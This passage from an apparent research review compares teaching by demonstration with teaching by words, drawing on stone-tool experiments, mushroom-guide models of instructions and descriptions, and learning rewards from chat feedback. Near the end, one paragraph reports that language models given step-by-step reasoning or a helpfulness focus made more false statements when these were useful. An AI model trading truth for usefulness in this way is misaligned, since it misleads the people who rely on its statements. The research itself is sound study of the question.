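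This fits the prediction that showing is enough for simple lessons and that symbols help when a demonstration is ambiguous. Some of the shift came from the design, because the first five rules were easy and came with maps on which touching worked well. The correlations are also rough because there were only thirteen pairs. The players had no words in the game, but they already understood the ideas of "square", "all" and "not", so they only had to invent signs for them.

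## When does showing work better, and do people then choose it?

Showing works better than telling when the lesson is a movement, such as how to strike a stone or which actions to perform in what order. Most of the lessons discussed so far were rules about features with common names, and using them took little physical skill. People who can choose a method tend to combine showing and telling, but researchers have seldom checked whether the combination they choose teaches best.

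### Teaching people to make stone tools

Several groups of researchers have compared ways of teaching flint knapping, the skill of hitting one stone with another to break off sharp flakes. Human ancestors were making tools this way about 2.5 million years ago. The researchers wanted to know whether passing on the skill could have favoured the evolution of language, but their experiments also compare showing and telling for a physical skill.

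In *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*, Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius (2018) tested 71 students. Three groups had five minutes of teaching from a skilled knapper, through speech alone, gesture alone or both, and a fourth group had no teaching. The students then had 20 minutes to make as many usable flakes as they could. The table shows the averages.

| Measure | No teaching | Speech | Gesture | Speech and gesture |
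|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 10 | 23 | 27 | 11 |
| Usable flakes | 4.3 | 3.3 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Usable share of all flakes | 15% | 19% | 27% | 30% |
| Cutting edge (mm) | 18.8 | 18.6 | 24.7 | 28.7 |
| Quality score | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.8 |

On all four measures, students taught only through speech did significantly worse than both groups who had gestures, and no better than students who had no teaching. The two groups with gestures didn't differ significantly. Cataldo and colleagues conclude that full language works here because of its gestures.

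The evidence that speech can't replace gesture is stronger than the evidence that speech adds nothing to it. Students who had both speech and gesture averaged higher than the gesture group on three of the four measures, but there were only 11. With groups of 11 and 27, a test would find a statistically significant difference only about half the time if the true difference in quality were as large as the one in the table.

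An earlier experiment with 184 people favoured speech. Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*, compared five conditions, each of which allowed more than the one before:

1. Learners saw only the flakes their tutor had made.
2. They also watched the tutor work.
3. The tutor could slow down, turn to give a better view and adjust the learner's grip.
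4. The tutor and learner could use any gestures.
5. They could also speak.

The estimated chance that a strike produced a usable flake rose across the five conditions, from 3% to 4%, 6%, 7% and 10%. Morgan and colleagues report strong evidence that speech improved on gesture across their six measures taken together. Cataldo and colleagues object that the improvement wasn't significant on any single measure. Both can be true, because several small differences in the same direction can add up to strong evidence. But the six measures came from the same people and the same stones, so they aren't six independent tests.

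Each learner then taught the next, in chains of up to ten people. By the fifth person, groups that had started with good teaching did about as well as those that had started with none. In the speech condition, people further along the chain talked less, and less of what they said about knapping was correct. They soon lost the idea of the right striking angle, but information about the edge of the striking surface lasted longer.

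Lombao, Guardiola and Mosquera (2017), in *Teaching to make stone tools*, studied the teaching of something closer to a rule. In the "alternating method", the knapper turns the stone over after each flake and strikes the scar the last flake left. Thirty beginners tried to learn this from an expert, using identical bricks instead of stones. Ten could only watch, ten could also communicate with the expert through gestures, and ten could watch, hear spoken instructions and ask questions. Half an hour after the lesson, they worked alone. The table shows the share of flakes they made by the alternating method.

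| Group | With the expert | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| Watching only | 6% | 2% |
| Gestures | 59% | 5% |
| Speech | 80% | 53% |

The expert's own figure was 93%. The gesture group could follow the method while the expert was there but lost almost all of it afterwards, whereas the speech group kept much of it. Individuals in the speech group varied a lot, though, with a mean of 8.4 alternating flakes when alone and a standard deviation of 5.9.

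Speech made less difference to physical skill. On an index of how much material each strike removed, the speech group averaged 14.0, the gesture group 10.4 and the group that only watched 6.0, compared with 23.0 for the expert. The difference between speech and gesture wasn't significant. Lombao and colleagues distinguish knowing a method from having the skill to carry it out, and speech clearly helped people know the method. That fits the robot game, since "turn it over and hit the last scar" is a short rule that is easy to put into words.

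### Why the stone-tool studies disagree

The conclusions differ partly because the studies meant different things by "verbal" teaching. Cataldo and colleagues' speech group was taught with words instead of gestures. Morgan and colleagues' speech group got words in addition to demonstrations, gestures and hands-on help, and Lombao and colleagues' group got them while watching the expert work. So only Cataldo and colleagues tested whether words can replace showing, while the other two studies tested whether adding words works better than showing alone.

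The results also depended on what the researchers measured. Cataldo and colleagues measured the number and quality of flakes, which depend heavily on how well someone strikes. Lombao and colleagues also checked whether learners followed a particular method. An earlier handaxe study by Putt and colleagues found a similar difference between method and skill. Morgan and colleagues describe its finding as follows: people who had spoken teaching copied the instructor's technique more accurately but lacked the skill to use it successfully.

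None of these studies suggests that demonstration alone is enough. In Morgan and colleagues' study, learners who watched a tutor did little better than those who saw only finished flakes. The researchers suggest that the striking action is too fast for an observer to pick up the details. These tutors earned money for their own performance, so they had no reason to make their actions easy to follow. The successful forms of showing also helped learners notice what mattered, for example by pointing to the right place to strike.

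The lessons were also very short for such a difficult skill. By comparison, the handaxe training in *Neuroplasticity enables bio-cultural feedback in Paleolithic stone-tool making* took about 80 hours. Morgan and colleagues accept that their groups might have reached the same skill level after much longer training.

### Remembering a sequence of actions

Demonstration also works better when the movements are easy but the learner has to remember several in order. In *The influence of input and output modality on following instructions*, Yang, Allen and colleagues (2015) had people hear, read or watch short sequences of actions on coloured shapes. People remembered more after watching, whether they then performed the actions or repeated them aloud. Hearing the instructions while watching didn't help further.

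Allen, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the effects of demonstration and enactment in facilitating recall of instructions*, had 48 participants either hear instructions such as "spin the triangle" or watch a silent video of a hand doing the same thing. Each sequence had four or five steps, and participants always recalled it aloud. They got 62% of the steps right after a demonstration and 48% after spoken instructions.

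Participants recalled .70 of the actions after watching and .54 after listening, but they remembered the shapes about equally well either way. So seeing someone spin a triangle helped them remember the spinning better than hearing it described, but not the triangle.

These results measure how well people retain a lesson, not how much the lesson conveys. The video and the sentence specify the same action, so the learner has nothing to infer from either. The sentences are also all instructions, whereas language did best in the robot game when teachers could describe features.

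A description can cover many cases at once, but a random sequence has no pattern to describe. Six actions and six shapes, used without repeats, make 720 × 720 = 518,400 possible five-step sequences. To convey one of them in words, a teacher has to list its steps.

### What a small null result can show

In *The Spatial Similarity Task*, Borzello, Supian and Chiba (2026) found no significant difference in performance between 15 people trained with verbal instructions and 20 trained without them (p = .264). They had built a virtual maze for comparing human memory with that of rats. The player goes to a target, waits seven seconds and then has to choose between the same place and a different one. Since rats can't follow verbal instructions, Borzello and colleagues wanted to know whether people needed them.

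This result shows that people can learn the task without words. Borzello and colleagues also take it to show that the two kinds of training produce comparable performance, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −4.5 to 15.7 points, so the result is compatible with a small advantage for one method or a large advantage for the other.

Another experiment in the same paper shows how much the width of this interval matters. Players did significantly better with a wide, curved monitor than with a flat one, and the interval ran from 1.8 to 9.1 points. Its midpoint, 5.5 points, is almost the same as the 5.6 for training, but only the more precise monitor estimate counts as significant. To show that two training methods are equally good, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a difference matters and then find an interval that lies entirely within that limit.

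The maze is also a weak test of teaching. Healthy young adults scored above 90% at most distances between the two places, which left little room for one method to do better. Participants only had to learn the task from the training, and their scores then depended on their memory for places. Borzello and colleagues describe the wordless training both as self-directed learning and as demonstration, so it isn't clear how much showing it included.

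### Why movements are harder to put into words

Movements vary continuously, while most everyday words cover a broad range. A strike on a stone has an angle, a force and a point of impact. If a tutor divides the angles from 0 to 90 degrees equally into "shallow", "medium" and "steep", each word covers 30 degrees. The tutor could say "70 degrees", but a beginner can't measure that in the middle of a swing. The tutor can avoid both problems by tilting the stone in the learner's hands to the right angle.

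Beginners also lack the vocabulary. Everyone in the robot game knew the word "pink", but few people know that knappers call the surface they strike the "platform". Morgan and colleagues think labels such as "platform angle" help by breaking the task into parts and identifying the important ones, and Lombao and colleagues think they help learners remember the method. But a tutor can teach the word "platform" most easily by pointing at one, which may partly explain why speech without gesture did so badly.

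Some movements are also easy to copy without understanding the reason for them. Someone who sees a hand spin a triangle only has to spin it too, while someone who watches a demonstration of a reward rule also has to infer the rule.

Copying has limits even with physical tasks, because no two natural stones are alike and a knapper has to adapt to each one. Even when Lombao and colleagues gave everyone the same bricks, learners who only watched the expert almost never reproduced the alternating method. They saw every movement but probably didn't notice which parts mattered.

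### What people do when they can choose

Young children teach mainly by showing, and they explain more as they get older. Strauss, Ziv and Stein found in 2002 that three-year-olds mostly demonstrated a game, while five-year-olds relied more on explanation. In *Development of Teaching Skills and Relations to Theory of Mind in Preschoolers* (2008), 46 children aged about three and a half to five and a half taught a board game to a confederate of the researchers. The older children taught for longer, explained more of the rules and used a wider range of methods.

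Children may keep demonstrating as they get older while also explaining more in words. *The development of children's teaching varies by cultural input* (2025) tested 146 children aged three to seven in the United States and China. The children learned to put a red piece, not a black one, inside a red square, and then taught puppets who had made mistakes. At every age, nearly all of them demonstrated the game. The odds that a child would also explain it in words were 3.7 times as high in the older half of the sample. Older children were also more likely to contrast right and wrong moves, as in "Do not use the black piece". That contrast is hard to convey by playing the game correctly.

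Children who were better at judging how much each puppet knew talked more, even after the researchers controlled for age group and preschool. This could mean that children explain more once they understand what a learner doesn't know. But the analysis didn't control for the children's language skills, which might explain both the better judgments and the extra talking.

In the same study, the odds of verbal teaching were about half as high among children from a traditional Chinese preschool as among the American children. The gap between the traditional preschool and a Chinese preschool with Western-style teaching was almost as large but narrowly missed statistical significance. The traditional preschool's teachers reported the most whole-class, teacher-directed lessons, so spending more time in such lessons doesn't seem to make children explain more. But each Chinese group came from a single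 Beijing preschool, so the differences may reflect those particular schools.

How adults teach also varies between cultures. *Teaching through collaboration* compares caregivers in the United States and Vanuatu, a country in the South Pacific. The American caregivers used a wider variety of teaching behaviours, such as encouragement and planning, when they helped children with a puzzle. The paper connects formal schooling with "direct active teaching", in which the teacher deliberately presents information, whether through words or physical instruction. The difference between cultures therefore isn't simply one between telling and showing. In some communities, adults expect children to learn by watching and joining in, without a separate lesson of either kind.

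People also mix methods when they teach robots. In *Challenges to decoding the intention behind natural instruction*, 44 people with no training taught a complex task to a simulated robot and could switch between methods whenever they liked. They did not know that a person was controlling the robot. *Towards Understanding How Humans Teach Robots* (Kaochar, Peralta and colleagues, 2011) also used a hidden operator. The teachers in that study could demonstrate, provide examples, reward or punish the robot's behaviour, and test what it had learned.

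According to a summary in *Unpacking Human Teachers’ Intentions for* (2021), Kaochar and colleagues recommend that a teaching system support one method for the main lesson and others for refining it, with tests along the way. Unlike Sumers and colleagues' proposal, their recommendation doesn't specify which method should come first.

### Do people choose what works?

There is little direct evidence that people choose the more effective method. To find out, researchers would need to let some teachers choose, assign others to a method at random, and compare how much each group's students learned. They would also need some tasks that favour words and others that favour demonstration.

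Studies that let people choose how to teach show which methods they prefer, but mostly not whether those methods help the learner. The children in the 2025 study taught puppets, which can't learn anything. The people who taught robots had a human operator on the other end, who could understand methods that a real robot might not.

Some older researchers also assumed that telling is better teaching than showing. *Teaching Everyday and School*, which examines how Mexican-American mothers teach, describes a model of effective teaching that Moreno drew in 1991 from earlier work. In this model, a good teacher talks a lot, asks many questions and demonstrates relatively little. Anyone who scores parents by this model will rate those who demonstrate more as worse teachers, however much their children learn.

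The best evidence that people choose what works comes from the game with little cars, in which teachers used invented signs mostly when pointing wasn't enough. Pairs that used more of these signs tended to score higher, but this is weak evidence that the signs caused their success.

Learners' opinions are only a partly reliable guide to how well teaching works. Cataldo and colleagues asked their students to rate how helpful the teaching had been on three questions, each scored from 1 to 5. Students taught only by speech gave lower ratings than those taught with gestures, and they also made worse flakes. But on two of the questions, the speech-only students gave significantly higher ratings than students who had received no teaching, even though their flakes were no better.

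## When do people give an instruction, and when do they describe what is valuable?

Teachers who use words also have to choose between instructions and descriptions, and there is better evidence about whether people choose well here. In the 2022 mushroom study, Sumers and colleagues argued that the better option depends on the horizon, the number of choices the learner still has to make. They also found that people mostly choose accordingly.

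### Weighing this patch against later ones

The guide in their model wants the tourist to earn as much as possible. With a horizon of H choices, the utility of an utterance is:

U = (1/H) × present + (1 − 1/H) × future

"Present" is the reward the tourist can expect in the patch the guide can see. "Future" is the average reward over all possible patches, because the guide doesn't know where the tourist will go next. The present patch gets all the weight if H is 1 and a quarter of the weight if H is 4.

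Both terms depend on how the tourist reacts. The model guide assumes that the tourist is a literal listener, who follows an instruction if possible and otherwise picks at random. Given a description, the tourist works out an expected value for each mushroom and picks each one with probability proportional to e^(3 × expected value). After hearing "spotted is worth 1", for example, the tourist expects a spotted mushroom to be worth 1 and any other to be worth 0, since an unmentioned feature is as likely to be good as bad. With one spotted mushroom and two others on offer, the tourist takes the spotted one about 91% of the time.

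A mushroom's value is the value of its colour plus the value of its texture.

| | Spotted (+1) | Solid (0) | Striped (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green (+2) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red (0) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Blue (−2) | −1 | −2 | −3 |

Suppose the guide and tourist are looking at a spotted red mushroom (1 point), a striped red one (−1 point) and a solid blue one (−2 points). "Take the spotted red one" earns the tourist 1 point now. A third of all patches contain a spotted red mushroom. In the rest, the tourist picks at random from the other eight kinds, which are worth −1/8 on average. The instruction therefore earns (1/3 × 1) + (2/3 × −1/8) = 0.25 points per later patch.

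"Green is worth 2" doesn't help the tourist in this patch, so they pick at random and can expect −0.67 points. But 64 of the 84 possible patches contain a green mushroom. Green mushrooms are worth 2 on average and the others −1, so a tourist who always took a green one when possible would earn an average of (64 × 2 − 20 × 1)/84 = 1.29 points per later patch. The literal listener's occasional mistakes reduce this to 1.28.

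The next table applies the formula to these two utterances and three others.

| Utterance | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 3 | H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| "Spotted is worth 1" | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| "Blue is worth −2" | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| "Green is worth 2" | −0.67 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| "Spotted is worth 2" (false) | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

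The instruction is best for a single choice. The true statement about spots overtakes it at a horizon of H = 2, and "Green is worth 2" does so at H = 3. As the horizon grows, the best true statement changes from the one about spots to the one about blue, then to the one about green. Sumers and colleagues found the same progression when they simulated a nearly perfect speaker in a patch where the spotted red mushroom was the best choice. The false statement also does well, which is a problem for the model.

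Even the best instruction prepares a listener poorly for later patches. In this game, a literal listener who is given an instruction earns a quarter of the named mushroom's value per later patch. That is 0.75 for "Take the spotted green one", compared with 1.28 for "green is worth 2".

The simulated speakers also used instructions more as Sumers and colleagues added mushrooms to the patch. With only three mushrooms, naming one feature is often enough to single out the best, so descriptions do nearly as well as instructions even at H = 1. In larger patches, several mushrooms are more likely to share the feature, while an instruction always identifies exactly one kind.

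### What people chose

To test the model, Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 people to play the guide and kept the 99 who passed the comprehension and attention checks. Each of them advised 28 fictional tourists, which produced 2,772 utterances. The guide could see one patch and the tourist's itinerary, which included zero, one or three further patches with unknown contents. The horizons were therefore 1, 2 and 4. Participants chose from drop-down menus of nine instructions and 16 descriptions. (The researchers left out "red", "solid" and the value 0 so that choosing a description wouldn't take much more effort.)

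Participants favoured instructions when the tourist was visiting one patch and descriptions when the tourist was visiting more than one. In total they gave 1,203 instructions and 1,569 descriptions. Of the 99 participants, 93 used both, three gave only instructions, and three gave only descriptions.

The shift between one patch and two was much larger than the shift between two and four (chi-squared values of 336 and 40, with p = .04 for the second). This fits the model, in which a true description can already beat an instruction at H = 2, but it also fits a simpler rule, such as "describe if the tourist will be alone later". Three horizons aren't enough to tell whether people weigh the number of later patches or mainly notice whether there are any.

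The experiment also made the trade-off unusually obvious. The researchers explained beforehand that a tourist would pick at random if the named mushroom was missing, told participants to consider the itinerary, and labelled the button for descriptions "Teach Them". The results show that people can follow this reasoning when it is explained to them. They are weaker evidence about ordinary conversation, where nobody announces how many choices the listener will face. Teachers in Chopra and colleagues' study did use many generics, as we would expect from the model, but every student had 50 new creatures to sort, so the study can't show whether that number affected how they taught.

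### Working out what the guide had in mind

A pragmatic listener can learn more from an instruction. If the guide says "take the spotted red one" and cares only about the patch in front of them, spotted red must be the best of the three. Since one of the alternatives was a striped red mushroom, spots must be better than stripes. The tourist can use this to choose in patches with no spotted red mushroom.

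How far a tourist should generalise from an instruction depends on how many later patches the guide had in mind. A guide who was thinking about many later patches and had to give an instruction would name the most valuable kind of mushroom overall. If the guide says to pick spotted red mushrooms, a tourist who wrongly assumes the guide was thinking that far ahead would conclude that they are among the best in the forest, when spotted green ones are worth three times as much. A tourist who wrongly assumes that the guide was thinking only of the present patch learns less than they could, but this is a safer mistake.

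Sumers and colleagues' solution is a pragmatic listener that infers the horizon and the reward function together. For an utterance u in patch s, the probability it gives to a set of weights w is:

P(w | u, s) ∝ P(w) × Σ P(H) × P(u | w, s, H)

The sum runs over the possible horizons (1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10, all equally likely at first), and the last term is the probability that a guide with that horizon would choose the utterance. Guides with short horizons prefer instructions, so the listener treats an instruction as evidence of a short horizon and generalises from it cautiously. A description suggests a longer horizon.

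The researchers gave the participants' 2,772 utterances to several simulated listeners. They measured each listener's average reward in unseen patches, where a listener picking at random would earn 0 and one with perfect knowledge would earn 1.75. Then they let each listener also learn from its own choices and measured its regret, or how much less it earned over 25 choices than a listener that always picked the best mushroom.

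| Listener | Reward per unseen patch | Regret after 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, told the true horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers the horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |

The listener that inferred the horizon did slightly better on reward in unseen patches than the one that knew it. Sumers and colleagues think this is because people didn't follow the model exactly, so a listener with some flexibility could adapt to what they did. The advantage was only 0.01 and depended on how consistently the listener expected guides to choose the best utterance. The researchers set this parameter to 3 because it gave good results on the same data. The two listeners tied to two decimal places at 2, and the one that knew the horizon did better at 1. The listener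 that knew the horizon also did better on regret at 3. It is safer to conclude that a listener loses little by not knowing the horizon, provided it doesn't commit to a wrong one.

Following instructions literally did more harm as the listener gained experience. In 57% of the instructions, the guide named a kind of mushroom that wasn't the most valuable, usually because the best kind wasn't there. A literal listener told to take solid green mushrooms kept taking them whenever they appeared, even after its own experience suggested that spotted green ones were better.

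Nearly all the benefit of pragmatic reasoning came from instructions. Compared with the literal listener, the listener that inferred the horizon earned 0.42 more per unseen patch from instructions and 0.07 less from descriptions. If it had taken descriptions literally and reasoned pragmatically only about instructions, it would have earned about 0.98 overall, more than any listener in the table.

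All of these listeners were computer programs, so the study doesn't show whether a real tourist would make the same inferences. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), which studies alerts in a time-critical task, notes that speaker models that plan around a changing listener had still been tested only on simulated listeners. Such listeners reliably fill in whatever the speaker leaves out and never allow for the possibility that the speaker missed something.

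People seem to have trouble adapting to a speaker who doesn't talk as they expect. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) compares how language models and people follow building instructions from a literal speaker and from a pragmatic one, who leaves out what the listener can infer. When the usual inferences stop working, some people keep making them with less confidence, while others start to guess. When feedback suggested that the pragmatic reading was probably wrong, the language models still usually chose it (Claude 92% of the time, GPT 79% and Gemini 70%). The experiment didn't vary the horizon, but a listener who has to infer it faces a similar problem, because the same words can mean different things from different speakers.

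People can also choose better signals than a speaker model predicts. *The role of joint utility and pragmatic reasoning in cooperative communication* (2025) compared a model speaker with participants who could fetch an item themselves or send a signal to a partner. The model's choices depended on how far the partner would have to walk and what reward they would get. In one set of trials with a barrier near the partner, 91% of participants sent the best signal and the model never did. The model's simulated partner interpreted signals only by their linguistic meaning. Human partners can also consider which request would have been sensible, and the participants may have relied on this.

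### Useful exaggerations that people avoid

The 2022 model doesn't take into account whether a description is true. In the example patch, "spotted is worth 2" is false but earns more than the true "spotted is worth 1" at every horizon in the table, because it makes the tourist more likely to take the spotted red mushroom. A tourist who thinks that spots are worth 1 takes it 91% of the time, and one who thinks they are worth 2 takes it more than 99% of the time.

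Participants almost always chose true descriptions anyway, which explains why pragmatic reasoning about descriptions backfired. The listener model assumed that guides would misstate values to be helpful, so when told that spots were worth 1, it assigned considerable probability to their being worth 2.

*Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) had already found this problem in simulations that used coloured shapes with the same nine values. The reward-maximising speaker made true statements only 36% of the time when it considered just the three objects in front of the listener. The listener then earned an average of 0.52 across other sets of three objects, slightly less than the 0.54 it would have earned from a speaker that picked true statements at random.

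Truthfulness rose to 53% when the speaker considered all nine objects, and the listener's average reward rose to 0.95. A speaker who made no random errors always said "green is worth 2", which is true, and the listener earned 1.28. Honesty is more useful when the speaker considers objects beyond the current patch, because a lie that helps in one patch can mislead the listener in others. But this speaker was always truthful partly because the highest value it could state was 2, so it could not exaggerate the value of green. If it could have said "green is worth 3", the listener would have chosen green objects a little more reliably and earned slightly more.

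The mushroom experiment alone doesn't show that people will give up reward to stay truthful. Participants may have assumed that a tourist would take whichever mushroom sounded best. "Spotted is worth 1" and "spotted is worth 2" would then work equally well, so participants could tell the truth without giving up any reward. To find out what people value, researchers needed a task in which truth and usefulness conflicted.

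Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, did this in two further mushroom experiments. Their starting point was the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, which asks speakers to be both truthful and relevant. They defined relevance as the reward the listener can expect after hearing the statement, and truthfulness as +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The speaker combines the two:

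U = λ × relevance + (1 − λ) × truthfulness

A speaker with λ = 0 cares only about truth, and one with λ = 1 only about the listener's reward. In the first experiment, participants chose from 30 statements about features. In the second, they saw a single statement and used a slider to show whether they would say it or stay silent. The researchers encouraged some participants to focus on truth and others on relevance. Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, which formalises the study and is hosted on co-author Robert Hawkins's website, lists the best-fitting values of λ for each group.

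| Emphasis | Choosing from 30 statements | Saying it or staying silent |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| None | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Relevance | 0.85 | 0.90 |

With no special emphasis, people cared about both truth and the listener's reward. In the formula, switching from a true statement to a false one lowers the speaker's score by 2 × (1 − λ), so a lie is worthwhile only if it raises the listener's expected reward by more than 2 × (1 − λ)/λ. At λ = 0.55 that is about 1.6 points. In the example patch, exaggerating the value of spots gains the tourist only 0.21 points. Even at λ = 0.85, where the required gain falls to 0.35 points, the true statement still scores higher. A moderate concern for truth is therefore enough to explain why participants in the 2022 experiment rarely exaggerated.

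The second experiment was a harder test because people could not choose a different statement that was both true and useful. Suppose a guide in the example patch can only say "red is worth 1" or say nothing. Red is worth 0, so the statement is false, but it steers the tourist away from the blue mushroom and raises the expected reward from −0.67 to −0.05. A guide free to choose any statement could do this honestly by saying "blue is worth −2". Without that option, people were more willing to make a false statement the more useful it was, so they weighed truth against usefulness rather than treating truth as an absolute rule.

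This difference between the tasks may be why the neutral value of λ was 0.55 in one experiment and 0.75 in the other. It also suggests that λ isn't a fixed measure of how honest someone is. The useful lie in this example would mislead a tourist with a longer horizon. A tourist who believed that red was worth 1 would pass over green mushrooms in later patches and earn an average of 0 points per patch, no more than by picking at random.

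Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, gave the same tasks to seven language models that are now well out of date. When the models chose from the 30 statements, asking them to reason step by step moved four of the seven strongly towards usefulness. Llama 2's λ, for example, rose from 0.56 to 0.80. Step-by-step reasoning also led most models to make more false statements. In the say-it-or-stay-silent task, GPT-4 Turbo was stricter than people, and with neutral instructions it refused to make false statements however useful they were. When Liu and colleagues told it to focus on being helpful, it was more willing to make a false statement the more useful the statement was, as people were without being told anything.

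### Inventing shorter ways to say it

The guides in these experiments spoke once, choosing from a fixed set of options. Partners who work together for longer can add to these options by agreeing on names for things that come up repeatedly.

McCarthy, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to communicate about shared procedural abstractions*, observed this in 49 pairs of people. The architect in each pair saw a picture of two towers, each made of four blocks, and typed messages telling the builder how to reproduce them. The builder couldn't write back, but the architect could see each block as it was placed. There were three different towers, and each of the three possible pairings appeared four times over 12 rounds.

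Builders were accurate from the start, with roughly one block out of place, and they improved. The architects used about 11 fewer words with each repetition. Their early messages described individual blocks, such as a "horizontal blue block", while later ones increasingly named whole towers, such as a "C shape" or an "L shape".

These are still instructions, since they specify what to build, not what is valuable. But a name, like a description, is worth the extra words when it is reused. Suppose it takes 20 words to explain a tower block by block, 10 more to name it "the C", and 3 to ask for it afterwards. The name adds 10 words if the tower comes up once, but saves 7 if it comes up twice.

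Reuse also helps explain why people named towers rather than larger or smaller units. Each tower appeared eight times, equally often on the left and the right. A name for a whole scene, with two towers in a particular order, would have been useful only about twice.

McCarthy and colleagues built a model with two parts. In the first, each partner keeps a library of building steps and adds a new one if it makes the towers seen so far much shorter to describe. A penalty on the size of the library keeps it from filling up with names that are rarely useful. In the second part, the architect decides between a long message that is sure to work and a short one that the builder might misunderstand. The utility of a message is:

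U = (1 − β) × Σ ln P(builder understands the step) − β × number of steps

β measures how much the architect dislikes long messages. The architect can send either eight unmistakable block instructions or two tower names, each of which the builder understands with probability p. The names are better if ln p is greater than −3β/(1 − β). At β = 0.1, the architect should use them only when p is above about 72%. At β = 0.3, the value that best matched people's behaviour, the threshold drops to about 28%. As the architect watches the builder respond correctly, p rises and names become the better choice more often.

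In simulations, architects with no penalty for long messages kept describing blocks throughout. Those with a penalty, β, above 0.5 had almost completely stopped by the third repetition, and their builders made more mistakes. The model always discovered pieces of towers, such as the pair of blocks at the lower left of both the C and the L, before whole towers. People rarely named such pieces, and McCarthy and colleagues don't know whether people failed to notice them or chose not to mention them.

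Pairs also settled on different names, so the wording differed more between pairs as the game went on. The same shape could be a "C shape" to one pair and an "upside-down U" to another. A short name that works for two people who have built the tower together may therefore mean little to a third.

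## How can a machine infer a reward function from what a teacher says?

When teachers can type anything, they mix praise, instructions and descriptions, so a machine that learns from their messages has to turn all of these into feature weights. Sumers and colleagues developed an early method for this in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* and tested it with live teachers.

The researchers first recorded how people teach each other. In 104 pairs, a learner played ten levels of the robot game and a teacher sent chat messages after each one. In this version, an object's colour determined whether it gained or lost points, and its shape determined how many. Teachers used evaluative feedback in 63% of the rounds, descriptions in 34% and instructions in only 6%. Some rounds contained more than one kind. Instructions were probably rare because it is easier to type "pink squares" than to list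 which objects to collect.

Teachers tended to start with descriptions and move to praise as their learners improved. On the sixth level, where learners did badly, this trend reversed. Starting with descriptions makes sense because praise is informative only about what the learner has already done.

### From a chat message to feature weights

The algorithm processes a message in five steps:

1. It splits the message at punctuation marks and handles each piece separately.
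2. A classifier, trained on 685 utterances that the researchers had labelled, decides whether the piece is evaluative feedback, an instruction or a description.
3. The program finds the features that the piece is about. For evaluative feedback, these are the features of the objects the learner has just collected. For an instruction, they are the features of the objects in the corner it names, and for a description, the features it mentions. The result is a list of numbers f, scaled to add up to 1.
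4. A sentiment dictionary called VADER rates the words from −1 to 1, and the program multiplies the rating by 30 to get a sentiment score ζ.
5. Bayesian linear regression adjusts the weights w so that they account for the sentiment, on the assumption that ζ = f·w plus some noise.

Every weight starts at 0 with a standard deviation of 5, which gives it a 95% chance of lying between −10 and 10. The noise has a variance of ½. After a first message, the new weight on feature i is therefore:

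w_i = 25 × f_i × ζ / (25 × Σf² + ½)

Suppose each of the nine combinations of colour and shape has its own feature. The table applies the formula to three messages, each sent to a learner who has heard no earlier messages.

| Message | Objects it is about | Sentiment | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good job" | The learner's two pink squares, two pink circles and one yellow triangle | +13 | Pink square and pink circle 13.7, yellow triangle 6.8 |
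| "Top left would have been better" | Three blue circles and two blue squares in that corner | +17 | Blue circle 18.9, blue square 12.6 |
| "Yellow is bad" | All yellow objects | −16 | Each yellow shape −15.1 |

"Good job" raises the weight on yellow triangles too, although the learner may have picked one up by mistake. If the teacher then adds "Yellow is bad", that weight falls from 6.8 to −9.1. The second message doesn't mention pink squares or pink circles, but their weights rise from 13.7 to 17.4, because if yellow is bad, the praise must have been for the pink objects.

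A weakness of the method is that it treats "better" in the instruction as praise for everything in the top left corner, when the word only makes a comparison. If the learner had just lost 20 points and would have lost only 5 in the top left, the teacher's message would be true, but the learner would wrongly conclude that the objects there were good.

### Two assumptions about what teachers mean

Sumers and colleagues call this version the literal learner. They also built a pragmatic learner, which adds two rules based on Grice's account of conversation.

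The pragmatic learner follows two rules. The first is that a bare mention counts as praise. Teachers often typed only "pink circles", which has no positive or negative words, so the learner gives neutral feedback a sentiment of +15. The second is that features the teacher leaves out probably aren't worth having. After each update, the learner makes a second one, with a sentiment of −30, for all the features the first didn't involve.

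Sumers and colleagues describe this as a gradual decay in the weights of unmentioned features. But negative updates keep lowering the weights past zero, so the learner comes to avoid these features unless later messages raise their weights.

The rules suit this game because teachers rarely described bad objects, but some messages would mislead the learner. "You took the yellow ones" may be a complaint, but it would count as praise for yellow because it has no negative word. "Yellow is bad" also lowers the weights on pink and blue. "Good job" lowers the value of everything the learner did not collect, including anything better in the other corners. The second rule also assumes that the teacher has mentioned everything important, which chat teachers in the 2020 game often hadn't.

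### Almost as good as a human learner

For the live test, Sumers and colleagues recruited 148 new people and paired each with one of three programs. The third program was a small neural network that learned to predict feature weights directly from the earlier pairs' messages and the objects their learners had collected. The researchers also replayed the earlier pairs' messages to all three programs.

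In a separate test, each program received one kind of message, drawn at random from many teachers, and then played 100 new levels. The table gives all the scores as a percentage of the best possible score, as Sumers and colleagues report them.

| Learner | Live teacher | Replayed messages | Evaluative only | Descriptions only | Instructions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 | 30.6 | 38.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |
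| Neural network | 35.0 | 25.3 | 54.3 | 53.2 | – |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 | 38.2 | 50.4 | 58.2 | 31.7 |
| Human | 44.3 | – | – | – | – |

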